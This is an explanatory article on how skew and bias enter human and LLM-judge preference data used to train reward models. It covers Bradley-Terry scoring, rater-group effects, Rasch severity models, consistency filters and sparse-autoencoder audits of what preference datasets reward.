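# Detecting bias in human and model feedback data: how automated audits work and where they fail

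## What is skew in feedback data, and where does it enter?

Feedback data are records of judgements about AI models' answers. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these judgements and use them to train a language model (a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a user) or to compare finished models. The people who judge are called raters or annotators. Many are paid contract workers, some are ordinary users who click a thumb up or down, and some are specialists such as doctors or lawyers. Other language models now do a growing share of the judging.

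Raters want different things from an answer. If their judgements consistently favour, for example, the tastes of one sex or political party, or the law of one country, a model trained on them can learn that skew and repeat it to all its users. A bias audit is a planned test for this kind of skew.

### From one choice to a trained model

The best-known training method of this sort is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects human preferences and fits a second model to them, and finally adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher with the second model.

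Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's tree that overhangs the garden. One answer suggests a friendly talk with the neighbour, and another sets out the user's legal rights. A rater picks the first, and the developer stores the request, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Such records are preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the datasets available for analysis often include timestamps, include rater identifiers less reliably, and usually don't record what raters had read beforehand or how long they had been on shift. Datasets often omit the strength of a preference too. Some early projects let raters answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced the result to chosen and rejected. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

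Next comes the reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an answer into a single number, the score. To get from choices to scores the developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Solving for the score gap gives r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the preference rate. Only gaps matter, since adding 5 to every score changes no probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning,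 therefore describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: preferences are transitive (anyone who ranks 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 also ranks 1 above 3), a single number can capture them, only the difference between scores matters, and it makes no difference who the rater is. These assumptions often fail in practice, and the last matters most for a bias audit.

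In the final step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. In the idealised result given by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly the score affects the new probability. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this method has the same problem because it contains no theory of whose preferences count.

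An LLM judge, a language model that compares or grades answers, can make the choice instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the judge receives a request, two answers and a written principle, and picks the better answer. The later steps stay the same. Much of the appeal is the price. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more and one machine preference less than a cent. LLM judges also grade finished models, so the same judge can help train a model and then grade it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, from July 2026, the company still engages human workers through data platforms for what it calls preference selection.

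### How recruitment can reverse the lesson

In the overhanging tree example, suppose the raters come from two groups (the figures are invented). In group A, 70% prefer the friendly talk, answer 1. In group B, 40% do. If 60% of the raters come from A, the pooled rate for answer 1 is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%, and the score gap is ln(0.58 / 0.42) = +0.32. If only 30% come from A, the pooled rate is 49% and the gap is −0.04. The first reward model therefore ranks the friendly talk higher and the second ranks the legal rights higher, even though no rater has changed an opinion. The ranking reverses when A's share of the raters falls below a third.

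Both gaps look small, but the last training step can enlarge them. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 10, then by Halpern and colleagues' formula, the trained model offers the friendly talk in 96% of cases after the first recruitment and in 40% after the second.

More ratings from the same pool would not correct this. With 1,000 independent ratings, the 49% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the developer might reasonably see a toss-up. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points, and the developer can be confident that answer 1 loses. That confidence is justified for the pool but not for anyone outside it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state the general rule that errors average out as the data grow if they are independent and centred on a stable target, while a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if the raters never influence one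 another.

The pooled gap of −0.04 also hides the fact that both groups have a preference, because it looks the same as indifference between two equally good answers. Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to treating raters as interchangeable, so that disagreements among them count as noisy readings of one shared truth. When raters want different things, fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote among people the developer chose.

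### Error, disagreement, skew and bias

Random error is the part of a judgement that would come out differently on another day, such as a misclick or a mistake from skimming a paragraph. It has no direction, so it averages out over many ratings. Some evidence suggests that it does not depend on who the rater is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two collections of human ratings, PluriHarms and PRISM, and found that demographic and psychological traits barely helped to predict how inconsistent a rater would be. A developer therefore could not fix inconsistency by excluding a particular type of rater. In PluriHarms, the topic mattered more than the individual.

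In honest disagreement, raters give different verdicts because they value different things, and each would give the same verdict again. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports on 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. People who rated the same answer on the same five-point scale differed in 85% of cases, but this figure includes both error and honest disagreement.

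Skew is a consistent lean toward one group, viewpoint or country, and collecting more judgements from the same source would not remove it. In the tree example, recruitment turned honest disagreement into skew. A lean can also have causes other than the raters' identity. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress at work might shift what raters reward, perhaps toward answers that rush to validate the user's feelings. This hypothesized effect has not yet been demonstrated, but the reasoning is sound, because raters who share a lean also agree with one another, so a quality check based on agreement would pass them.

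Bias is skew that is wrong by some stated standard. Anyone who claims a pool is biased must name the standard, because the same pool can meet one and fail another. A panel with 30% of its members from group A matches the makeup of a town where 30% of the people belong to A, but not that of a country where half do.

An LLM judge shows demographic bias if it grades a job application lower when an auditor changes only the applicant's name, by the standard that a name has no bearing on qualification. Political bias favours one side of a public controversy. Raters might reward essays that support one party's tax plan and mark down equally well-argued essays that support the other's, which violates a standard of equal treatment. Jurisdictional bias treats one place's rules as though they held everywhere, as when the user with the overhanging tree names no country and the model answers from Californian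 law. If the standard is that advice must be valid where the user lives, the answer does not meet it for a user in Leeds. Some of these standards are more widely accepted than others. Hardly anyone thinks a name should affect a grade, but people disagree about political neutrality. It is even harder to tell a bias from a real difference between cases when expert judgement is the only standard.

### Where skew enters

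Skew enters most visibly through recruitment. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, its researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that they also tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The screening served that goal, but it skewed the data as a measure of what users prefer.

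Groups of raters differ in their judgements, and Ali and colleagues tested whether these differences reach the trained model. They trained seven language models separately on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that scored 0.035 lower on the study's measure of toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher in emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. These effects are modest, and all the requests concerned gender. The answers were scored by a language model, GPT-4o-mini, though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

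Using an LLM judge changes the recruitment problem without removing it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and machine preferences are "low-noise and high-bias". A judge model's verdicts are consistent, and so are its biases, so a developer who buys a million verdicts has in effect hired one rater a million times. Human data, however, are low in bias only when the raters resemble the people whose judgement is supposed to count, and the panel in the tree example may not.

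The rating format and the way disagreements are handled also matter. In the same experiments by Ali and colleagues, ratings on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, while a simple agree-or-disagree format reduced it by 0.198. That difference is as large as the one between women's and men's ratings. Handling disagreement differently had an even larger effect: the reduction fell to 0.158 with a majority vote and to 0.039 when only unanimous verdicts were kept. Having less data may explain part of this, since the agree-or-disagree format dropped neutral ratings and the unanimity rule discarded most of the items. Even so, an audit that recorded who the raters were but ignored the rating format would miss an influence of similar size.

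Skew also enters through the answers raters are shown, because raters cannot express a preference for something they are not offered. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a grieving user who might want either religious comfort or a secular reply. If the model produces only secular replies, no number of ratings will show that the user wanted a religious one. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models on everyday requests. People's preferences varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression, but the models' English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive end. When a model wrote four answers to one request, the set contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a security-minded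 one 30% of the time. Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised those shares to 60% and 53%. Here too, an LLM judge classified the answers, and it was 80 to 91% accurate on answers whose leaning the researchers already knew.

The selection can also change the order of the answers on the list. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their average win rate against the others on the list. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer X to answer Y, and the developer adds a poor answer Z, which loses to X with 60% of raters and to Y with 90%. If raters see every pair equally often, X now wins 57.5% of its comparisons and Y wins 67.5%, so Y ranks above X even though most raters still prefer X to Y. Near-copies of one answer, which language models readily produce, can distort scores in a similar way.

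Finally, the model has its own biases before it is trained on the feedback data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". The shared preference data cannot explain that difference.

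### The parts of an audit

Every bias audit needs a comparison, a measure, a standard and a decision rule. The comparison is between two things that should match, such as the ratings of two groups, or one judge's grades for the same text under two names. The measure expresses the difference as a number. The standard is what that number should be, with the reasons for it. The decision rule sets how far the result must be from the standard, and how sure the auditor must be, before the auditor calls it bias.

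In the tree example, suppose that half the product's users belong to each group, and that the developer's stated standard is to reflect those users. A representative panel would then prefer answer 1 at a rate of 55%. The auditor decides in advance to report a bias if the actual pool's rate differs from that figure by more than 5 percentage points and the difference's 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The pool with 30% from A is 6 points off and, with 1,000 ratings, fails the audit. The pool with 60% from A is 3 points off and passes. With a limit of 2 points and plenty of ratings, both would fail. The results might also change if the standard were the verdict of a panel of property lawyers. An auditor who sets the limit after seeing the data can obtain either result, which is why Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk publish their effect-size thresholds before the pilot study they propose.

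The auditor must also decide which stage to examine, since balanced preference data can still yield a skewed reward model, as the Gemma and Llama pair shows. Companies keep most of their preference data private, so nobody outside can check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its raters received, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*. That leaves independent auditors to choose among open datasets, open reward models and the answers of finished models.

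## Do different groups of raters judge the same answers differently?

Different groups of raters often judge the same answers differently, but gaps between group averages are usually small compared with the differences among individuals within each group. An auditor can infer little about any single rater from a small gap. The gap can still change a reward model, because training pools the ratings of many people.

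### Estimating a group difference

The obvious method is to average each group's ratings and compare the averages. This misleads when the groups rated different answers, or when a few busy raters supplied most of one group's ratings. Researchers therefore ask several people to rate each item (an answer, a comment or an image), ask each person to rate many items, and record who the raters are. They then fit a mixed-effects model, also known as a multilevel model, which splits every rating into parts. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, use this form for rating scales:

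rating = β₀ + group effects + uᵢ + vⱼ + error

Here β₀ is the average rating for a reference group, and the group effects are the other groups' differences from it. The rater term uᵢ is how much rater i differs from others in the same group, and the item term vⱼ is how much item j differs from the average item. Suppose a rater gives a comment 4 out of 5 for offensiveness. The overall average is 2.5, the comment is 1.0 above it, the rater's group is 0.2 above it, and the rater is 0.5 below the group. The model then predicts 2.5 + 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 3.2, and the remaining 0.8 is error.

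Saakyan and colleagues fit the model first without group effects and then with them. They use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether adding the groups improves the fit more than chance would. They also compare the variance of the rater terms between the two fits. If the variance falls from 0.40 to 0.38, the recorded groups account for 5% of the differences between raters.

The rater term prevents false confidence in differences between groups. Without it, the model would treat 50 harsh ratings from one woman as 50 independent pieces of evidence about how women rate.

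### Severity

Examiners in schools face a similar problem, since a pupil's mark should not depend on who happens to read the essay. Severity is a rater's tendency to give low scores whatever the quality of the work. If different people grade two equally good language models, one harsh grader can make one of the models look worse, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out. They recommend a tool from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model:

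ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater picks category k, say "good", and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the category just below, "fair". θ is the answer's quality, and δ is the difficulty of the criterion, since it may be harder to score well on accuracy than on fluency. ρ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the threshold between the two categories. If θ − δ − τₖ equals 1 and the choice is between "good" and "fair", a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 picks "good" 82% of the time, and a severe rater at +0.5 picks it 62% of the time.

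The model can separate severity from quality only if different raters have rated some of the same answers. If Ann rates answers 1 to 50, Ben rates answers 51 to 100 and Ben's scores are lower, then either Ben is harsher or his answers were worse, and there is no way to tell which from the data. The model could separate the two explanations if Ann and Ben had both rated some of the answers, or if a third person had rated answers from both sets.

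Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to summaries of news articles that 15 trained raters had scored for OpenAI on seven-point scales. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries.

Raters who differ in severity should disagree, so disagreement alone doesn't show that they rated poorly. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) concludes that each rater should apply a personal standard consistently, because the statistical model can then correct for it. Experts also differ in severity. *VetScore* (2026) reports systematic differences in how veterinary students and practitioners used a scale for potential harm.

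A stricter group of raters will skew safety labels and quality scores, but severity matters less for preference data, because a rater who marks down both answers in a pair equally still makes the same choice between them. The group will skew pairwise choices only if it is stricter about one kind of answer than another.

Different groups of raters often judge the same answers differently. Most severity models assume that a rater is equally severe toward every item from first to last, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises as unrealistic. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters judged the toxicity of posts about various social groups. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. A single "outsider" effect would average these opposite gaps and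 could come out near zero. To detect them, the model needs an interaction term, which lets the group difference vary with the subject of the post.

Language models also differ in how severely they judge. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed 33 models on a hate speech scale set by human ratings. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have a higher threshold for marking a comment as hateful (correlation 0.52). A developer who replaces an LLM judge with a more capable one may therefore change the standard unintentionally.

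### A significant difference can be a small one

In an invented example, two groups of 100 raters score the same answers from 1 to 5. The first group averages 2.8 and the second 3.0. Within each group, individual raters' averages have a standard deviation of 0.6.

The standard error of the difference is √(0.6²/100 + 0.6²/100) = 0.085. The difference of 0.2 is statistically significant, since z = 0.2 / 0.085 ≈ 2.4, above the usual cut-off of 1.96. Each group mean lies 0.1 from the overall mean of 2.9, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within groups is 0.6² = 0.36, so group explains 0.01 / 0.37, or 2.7%, of the variation between raters. Someone guessing a rater's group from the rater's average would be right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

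With 1,000 raters in each group, z would rise to about 7.5, but the share explained would stay at 2.7%. The z value depends on how much data the auditor has, so it does not measure how much group membership matters.

Although group explains little about an individual rater's scores here, it explains a good deal about the average score of a panel drawn from a single group. Developers usually work with panel averages, in which individual quirks largely cancel. The mean of 100 raters from one group varies by only about 0.06 from panel to panel, but replacing a panel from the first group with one from the second would raise the average score by 0.2. If a developer blocks answers that score above 2.9 for harm, the choice of panel could decide many borderline cases.

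### How much do demographics explain?

Pei and Jurgens (2023) ran an early large test in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, using a dataset they built called POPQUORN. In one task, 262 people from a sample matched to the US population by sex, age and race each rated the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments on a five-point scale, producing 13,036 annotations, or 8.7 per comment. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored the same comments 0.18 points higher, White raters 0.10 lower and Hispanic raters 0.41 lower. People aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 higher than the youngest group. Men and women did not differ significantly.

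The model behind these figures included a term for the comment but not for the rater, so it probably overstated the certainty of the results. Kish's design effect, a standard correction for clustered data, gives a rough idea of how much. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ (no longer a severity) is the correlation between one person's ratings after allowing for the comment. If we assume ρ is 0.1, 50 ratings per person would give a design effect of 5.9 and make the standard errors 2.4 times larger. The z value for Black raters would fall from 4.1 to 1.7, below the cut-off, while the one for people aged 60 to 64 would fall from 6.2 to 2.5 and stay above it.

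Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, show such a change in real data. They used 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had labelled as sexist or not. In a simple regression, women were slightly more likely than men to label a tweet sexist, and the difference was highly statistically significant. Once the researchers added terms for the tweet and the rater, neither gender nor age had a significant effect. Some differences by ethnicity, region and schooling remained.

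The paper's summary attributes 8% of the variance in labels to demographics, but its own figures do not support this. The estimated variances are 33.7 for tweets, 5.5 for raters and 0.3 for language. A logistic model, the kind used for yes-or-no labels, also has a built-in error variance of π²/3, about 3.3. Tweets, raters and language together make up 92.3% of the total, exactly the share that Mohammadi and colleagues report, and the remaining 7.7% is the built-in error. This total does not include demographic effects, so the 8% cannot be used as an estimate of their influence. The figures do show that labels varied far more between tweets than between raters.

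Saakyan and colleagues measured the influence of demographics more directly in eight safety datasets, by checking how much demographics reduced the variance between raters. The reduction averaged 5.25%, and adding raters' cultural region instead had an effect of similar size. Demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets. Much as in the invented example, statistical significance did not reliably indicate the size of the effect. In a dataset with 4,300 raters, demographics were highly significant but explained 0.8% of the variance between raters, while in one with about 500 raters, they explained 10.5% but were not significant.

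One of the eight was PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. It records its raters' backgrounds in unusual detail, including age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment, marital status, and countries of birth and residence. About 1,300 people held their own conversations with chatbots and scored the replies. The scores show what people want in conversations they chose themselves, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. But nearly every conversation has only one rater, so if older people score replies lower, it may be because they are stricter or because they ask about things that chatbots handle badly. Demographics explained 2.7% of the variance between PRISM's raters, and some of that may reflect their choice of topic.

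### From the group to the person

The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from a group average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps to predict individual ratings. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans to train a neural network with a separate output layer for each rater. They then added layers shared by raters of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled raters among the groups at random.

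The real groups did no better than the random ones. For women's ratings, the network scored 62.2 out of 100 on an accuracy measure without group layers, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. But the network had already learned from about 22 ratings per person, so the experiment shows only that demographics add little once a person's own ratings are available. A group average might still be a useful first guess for a new rater.

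A finding can be accurate about a group of raters and still mislead about individual members. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers the unstated rules that raters seem to follow and finds some that are distinctive to particular demographic groups. It cautions against treating these rules as a guide to any one member's values, partly because everyone belongs to several groups and the findings for those groups can conflict.

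### Intersecting groups and small cells

An audit that looks at age and ethnicity separately can miss a view that young Black raters share but that neither young raters nor Black raters hold as a whole. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) applied multilevel models to this problem in ratings of chatbot conversations. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presented DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-made images with equal numbers of raters in every combination of its demographic groups. The paper uses an index of cohesion that exceeds 1 when members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. Generation Z raters as a whole scored only 1.03, while Black Generation Z raters scored 1.38.

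Part of that jump comes from ethnicity alone, since Black raters of all ages also had a high index. Evidence for a real intersection requires an interaction term, which measures the effect of a combination of traits beyond their separate effects added together. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether age, gender and ethnicity work differently in different cultural regions, and found a significant improvement in only one of the eight datasets. That dataset had the most ratings and was the only one whose creators had balanced age and gender within each region. The other seven may not have had the effect, or may have lacked the data needed to detect it.

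Dividing raters by more categories quickly leaves too few people in each group. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports 2,535 demographic combinations among the 17,280 raters in one toxicity dataset, an average of about seven people per combination, or cell. With the standard deviation of 0.6 from the invented example, the average of seven raters has a margin of error of about 0.44 points, more than twice the 0.2-point difference the auditor is looking for. A comparison of two such cells would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting that difference (its statistical power). Testing all 2,535 cells at the 5% level would also produce about 127 false alarms if no cell truly differed.

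Researchers often respond by merging or dropping small groups. Mohammadi and colleagues removed 69 of their 725 raters for this reason, including the three who identified as Middle Eastern. A multilevel model can instead keep small groups and pull their estimates toward the general average, with a stronger pull for groups with fewer raters. Suppose true group averages typically differ by 0.1 and one group scores 0.5 above the rest. The model would report a difference of about 0.08 if that group had seven raters and 0.37 if it had 100. This prevents many false alarms, but a small group with a truly unusual view will look almost ordinary unless researchers recruit more of its members.

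### Are inconsistent ratings preferences at all?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the assumption made so far that a rating expresses something the rater thinks. One PRISM rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged 57% to be non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion on the matter. Another 32% looked like opinions made up on the spot, where different aspects of the reply could have come to mind each time.

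In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Inconsistency therefore went with a more permissive outlook and was not neutral noise. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict for 18.6% of requests. In their appendix, which simulates panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when only consistent raters voted and 11 changed when only inconsistent raters did. If the 18.6% adds the two, removing inconsistent raters changed the verdict for about 11% of requests.

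Their measure of inconsistency could also flag raters for distinguishing between requests on the same theme. For each rater, they compared how much the harm scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied across random selections of that rater's scores. A rater who gives every drug-related request a 90 looks consistent, while one who gives 90 to a request for a drug recipe and 10 to a question about treating an overdose looks inconsistent, even though the second rater may be judging each case on its merits. Removing raters like the second would leave a panel that rates whole topics as harmful. Inconsistency had little to do with demographic traits, so the filter would not have singled out one sex or ethnic group, but it could still have removed raters who share a point of view.

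Filters that favor raters who agree with the others can also remove a demographic group. If 80 of 100 raters consider a set of disputed comments harmful and 20 do not, a member of the majority agrees with 80% of the other raters and a member of the minority with 19%. Someone who clicks at random agrees with about half. A filter that drops the raters with the least agreement would remove the whole minority before any random clicker, and it would keep a cheat who marks everything harmful. If the minority came mostly from one community, that community's view would disappear from the data.

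*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters for removing spammers on two datasets where earlier checks had identified the spammers. Most spammers' ratings looked like everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer. The filters often removed honest dissenters instead. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of the raters, the average ratings moved away from the genuine raters' average.

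Comparing raters with their own earlier answers is safer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of the items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and estimate that repeating 5% adds about 5% to the cost. A rater who disagrees with the others but answers consistently passes this test. However, repeats cannot show whether two groups understood the question in the same way. If one group takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent, and the remedy is to write a clearer question.

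### Could working conditions shift the ratings?

Demographic analysis treats a rater's outlook as stable, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's untested hypothesis, discussed earlier, suggests that stress at work may change it. Workers who label violent or abusive material might carry the strain into later preference work, or the preference work itself might include conversations about abuse and suicide. In either case, strained raters would favour answers that comfort at length before offering advice.

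Their arithmetic shows why a modest shift could matter. Suppose raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain raises the chance of picking the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The pooled rate then rises from 50% to 53%, which creates a score gap of 0.12. Under the idealised training formula from the previous section, with β = 10, the trained model would give the comforting answer 77% of the time instead of 50%. Shared conditions would also make the result look more certain than it is. If 1,000 raters worked in teams of 200 and ratings within a team had a correlation of 0.1, they would provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

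All these inputs are illustrative. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from preference work. A warmer model is also weak evidence, because its developer may have wanted warmth. The most direct test would be to follow individual raters over time and check whether their preference for comforting answers grows as they see more distressing material, which would require company records. If ratings stayed stable after allowing for topic and for changes in the instructions, the hypothesis would be much weaker.

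If workload affects how raters judge answers, differences between demographic groups are harder to interpret. Suppose a company sends most of its distressing conversations to a contractor in one city. The raters there will share both a background and a workload. If an auditor fits a mixed-effects model that includes only background, any effect of workload will look like an effect of background. To separate the two effects, the auditor would need shift and assignment records, and raters of similar background who did different work.

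## What do preference datasets reward, and can it be found without a hypothesis?

Many preference datasets contain no information about the raters, so an auditor can't compare groups of raters. The auditor can still compare the chosen answers with the rejected ones and look for what the chosen ones have in common.

Auditors can test a preference dataset for a bias they already suspect. If they think raters favour long answers, for example, they can count the words in each pair of answers and check how often the longer one won. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for known problems, including biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence, and found that all three persist. Such tests are easy to run and interpret, but they mostly find biases that somebody thought to look for.

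The alternative is to have a program propose differences between the answers and then test each one. Running more tests produces more false alarms, as with comparisons of many small groups of raters. The usual safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which reduces statistical power. With 32 tests, the auditor needs about twice as much data as with one to detect the same effect equally reliably, so a single test is still better when the auditor already suspects a particular bias.

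### From pairs of answers to a list of features

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets without starting from a hypothesis. They first converted each answer to an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one embedding from the other. The result reflects how the answers differ, but a person can't interpret it.

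To make it readable, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs its input from a short list of intermediate values, called features. It had 32 features, about four of which were active (not zero) for any one pair. These limits favour features that represent common differences, because a feature that helps with only a few pairs does little to reduce the total error. In the example of the overhanging tree, the active features might be "suggests talking to people" and "cites rules or rights". A positive value would mean that answer A does more of this, and a negative value that answer B does. Using 32 features is a compromise. On one dataset, 128 features yielded 72 distinct differences instead of 24, but using more features did not improve predictions of what raters chose.

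In the second step, a language model read five pairs in which a feature had a large value and wrote a short description of what set the answers apart. A smaller model then took 300 other pairs and marked, from the description alone, which answer fitted it better. Fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. Movva and colleagues dropped features whose fidelity was not statistically significant, which left about 20 of the 32 in an average dataset. This test is lenient, since with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 would pass. The mean fidelity was 0.33, so the descriptions are rough labels, and Movva and colleagues advise users to read the underlying pairs as well.

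Only the third step uses the raters' choices. It is a logistic regression, run separately for each feature:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + βz + γℓ)))

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, α is a constant, and β and γ measure how strongly the feature and the length difference are associated with winning. The length term matters because features often correlate with length. Refusals are short, for instance, so if raters disliked short answers, refusals would look unpopular even if no rater minded the refusal itself.

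Movva and colleagues convert β into a change in win rate. This is an answer's chance of winning when it has more of the feature than the other answer, minus its chance when it has less, with length held constant. A change of −31 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other answer wins about 65.5%.

### How much do the features explain?

Movva and colleagues used AUC to compare predictions from the features with those of a reward model trained on the same choices. AUC is the chance that the prediction for response A is higher in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won, so guessing gives 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance, calculated for each dataset and then averaged.

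That average covers widely different results. The figure was 93% for LMArena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, but only 30% for HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers. More than two-thirds of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF therefore has no description, and a skew in that part could go unnoticed. Most of that loss occurred before the autoencoder was applied, since predictions from the full embeddings reached only 0.647 on HH-RLHF, against 0.789 for the reward model.

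A second check used explanations that some raters had written for their choices. An LLM judge compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features and found that 60.4% matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This supports the view that the features concern things raters notice, although the high rate for inactive features suggests that many descriptions are broad enough to match by accident. The check does not confirm which way the raters leaned, because the judge ignored direction. A feature about emojis, for example, counted as a match whether the rater liked or disliked them.

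### What the choices favoured

The table lists some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found. They excluded requests with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics problems, so the effects concern taste and judgement.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
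| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Preference datasets can contradict one another. LMArena's voters tended to vote against refusals, while HH-RLHF's raters rated down answers to requests that the model should have refused. Developers often mix several datasets to train one model, so opposite preferences may cancel out or combine unpredictably.

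Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset after their survey in five countries. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Movva and colleagues left out the two-thirds of comparisons that are not in English, so their results describe at most the remaining third.

The drop of 34 points for sustainability probably occurred because raters rejected advice that nobody had asked for. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for environmental reasons. Another wanted help building a website and got advice about renewable energy for web hosting. The dataset's design may have encouraged such answers, because Zhang and colleagues had prompted a model to write answers with diverse values. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves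 in the political centre or on the left. Still, irrelevance may not explain the whole drop, because the size of the effect varied significantly with raters' politics and country.

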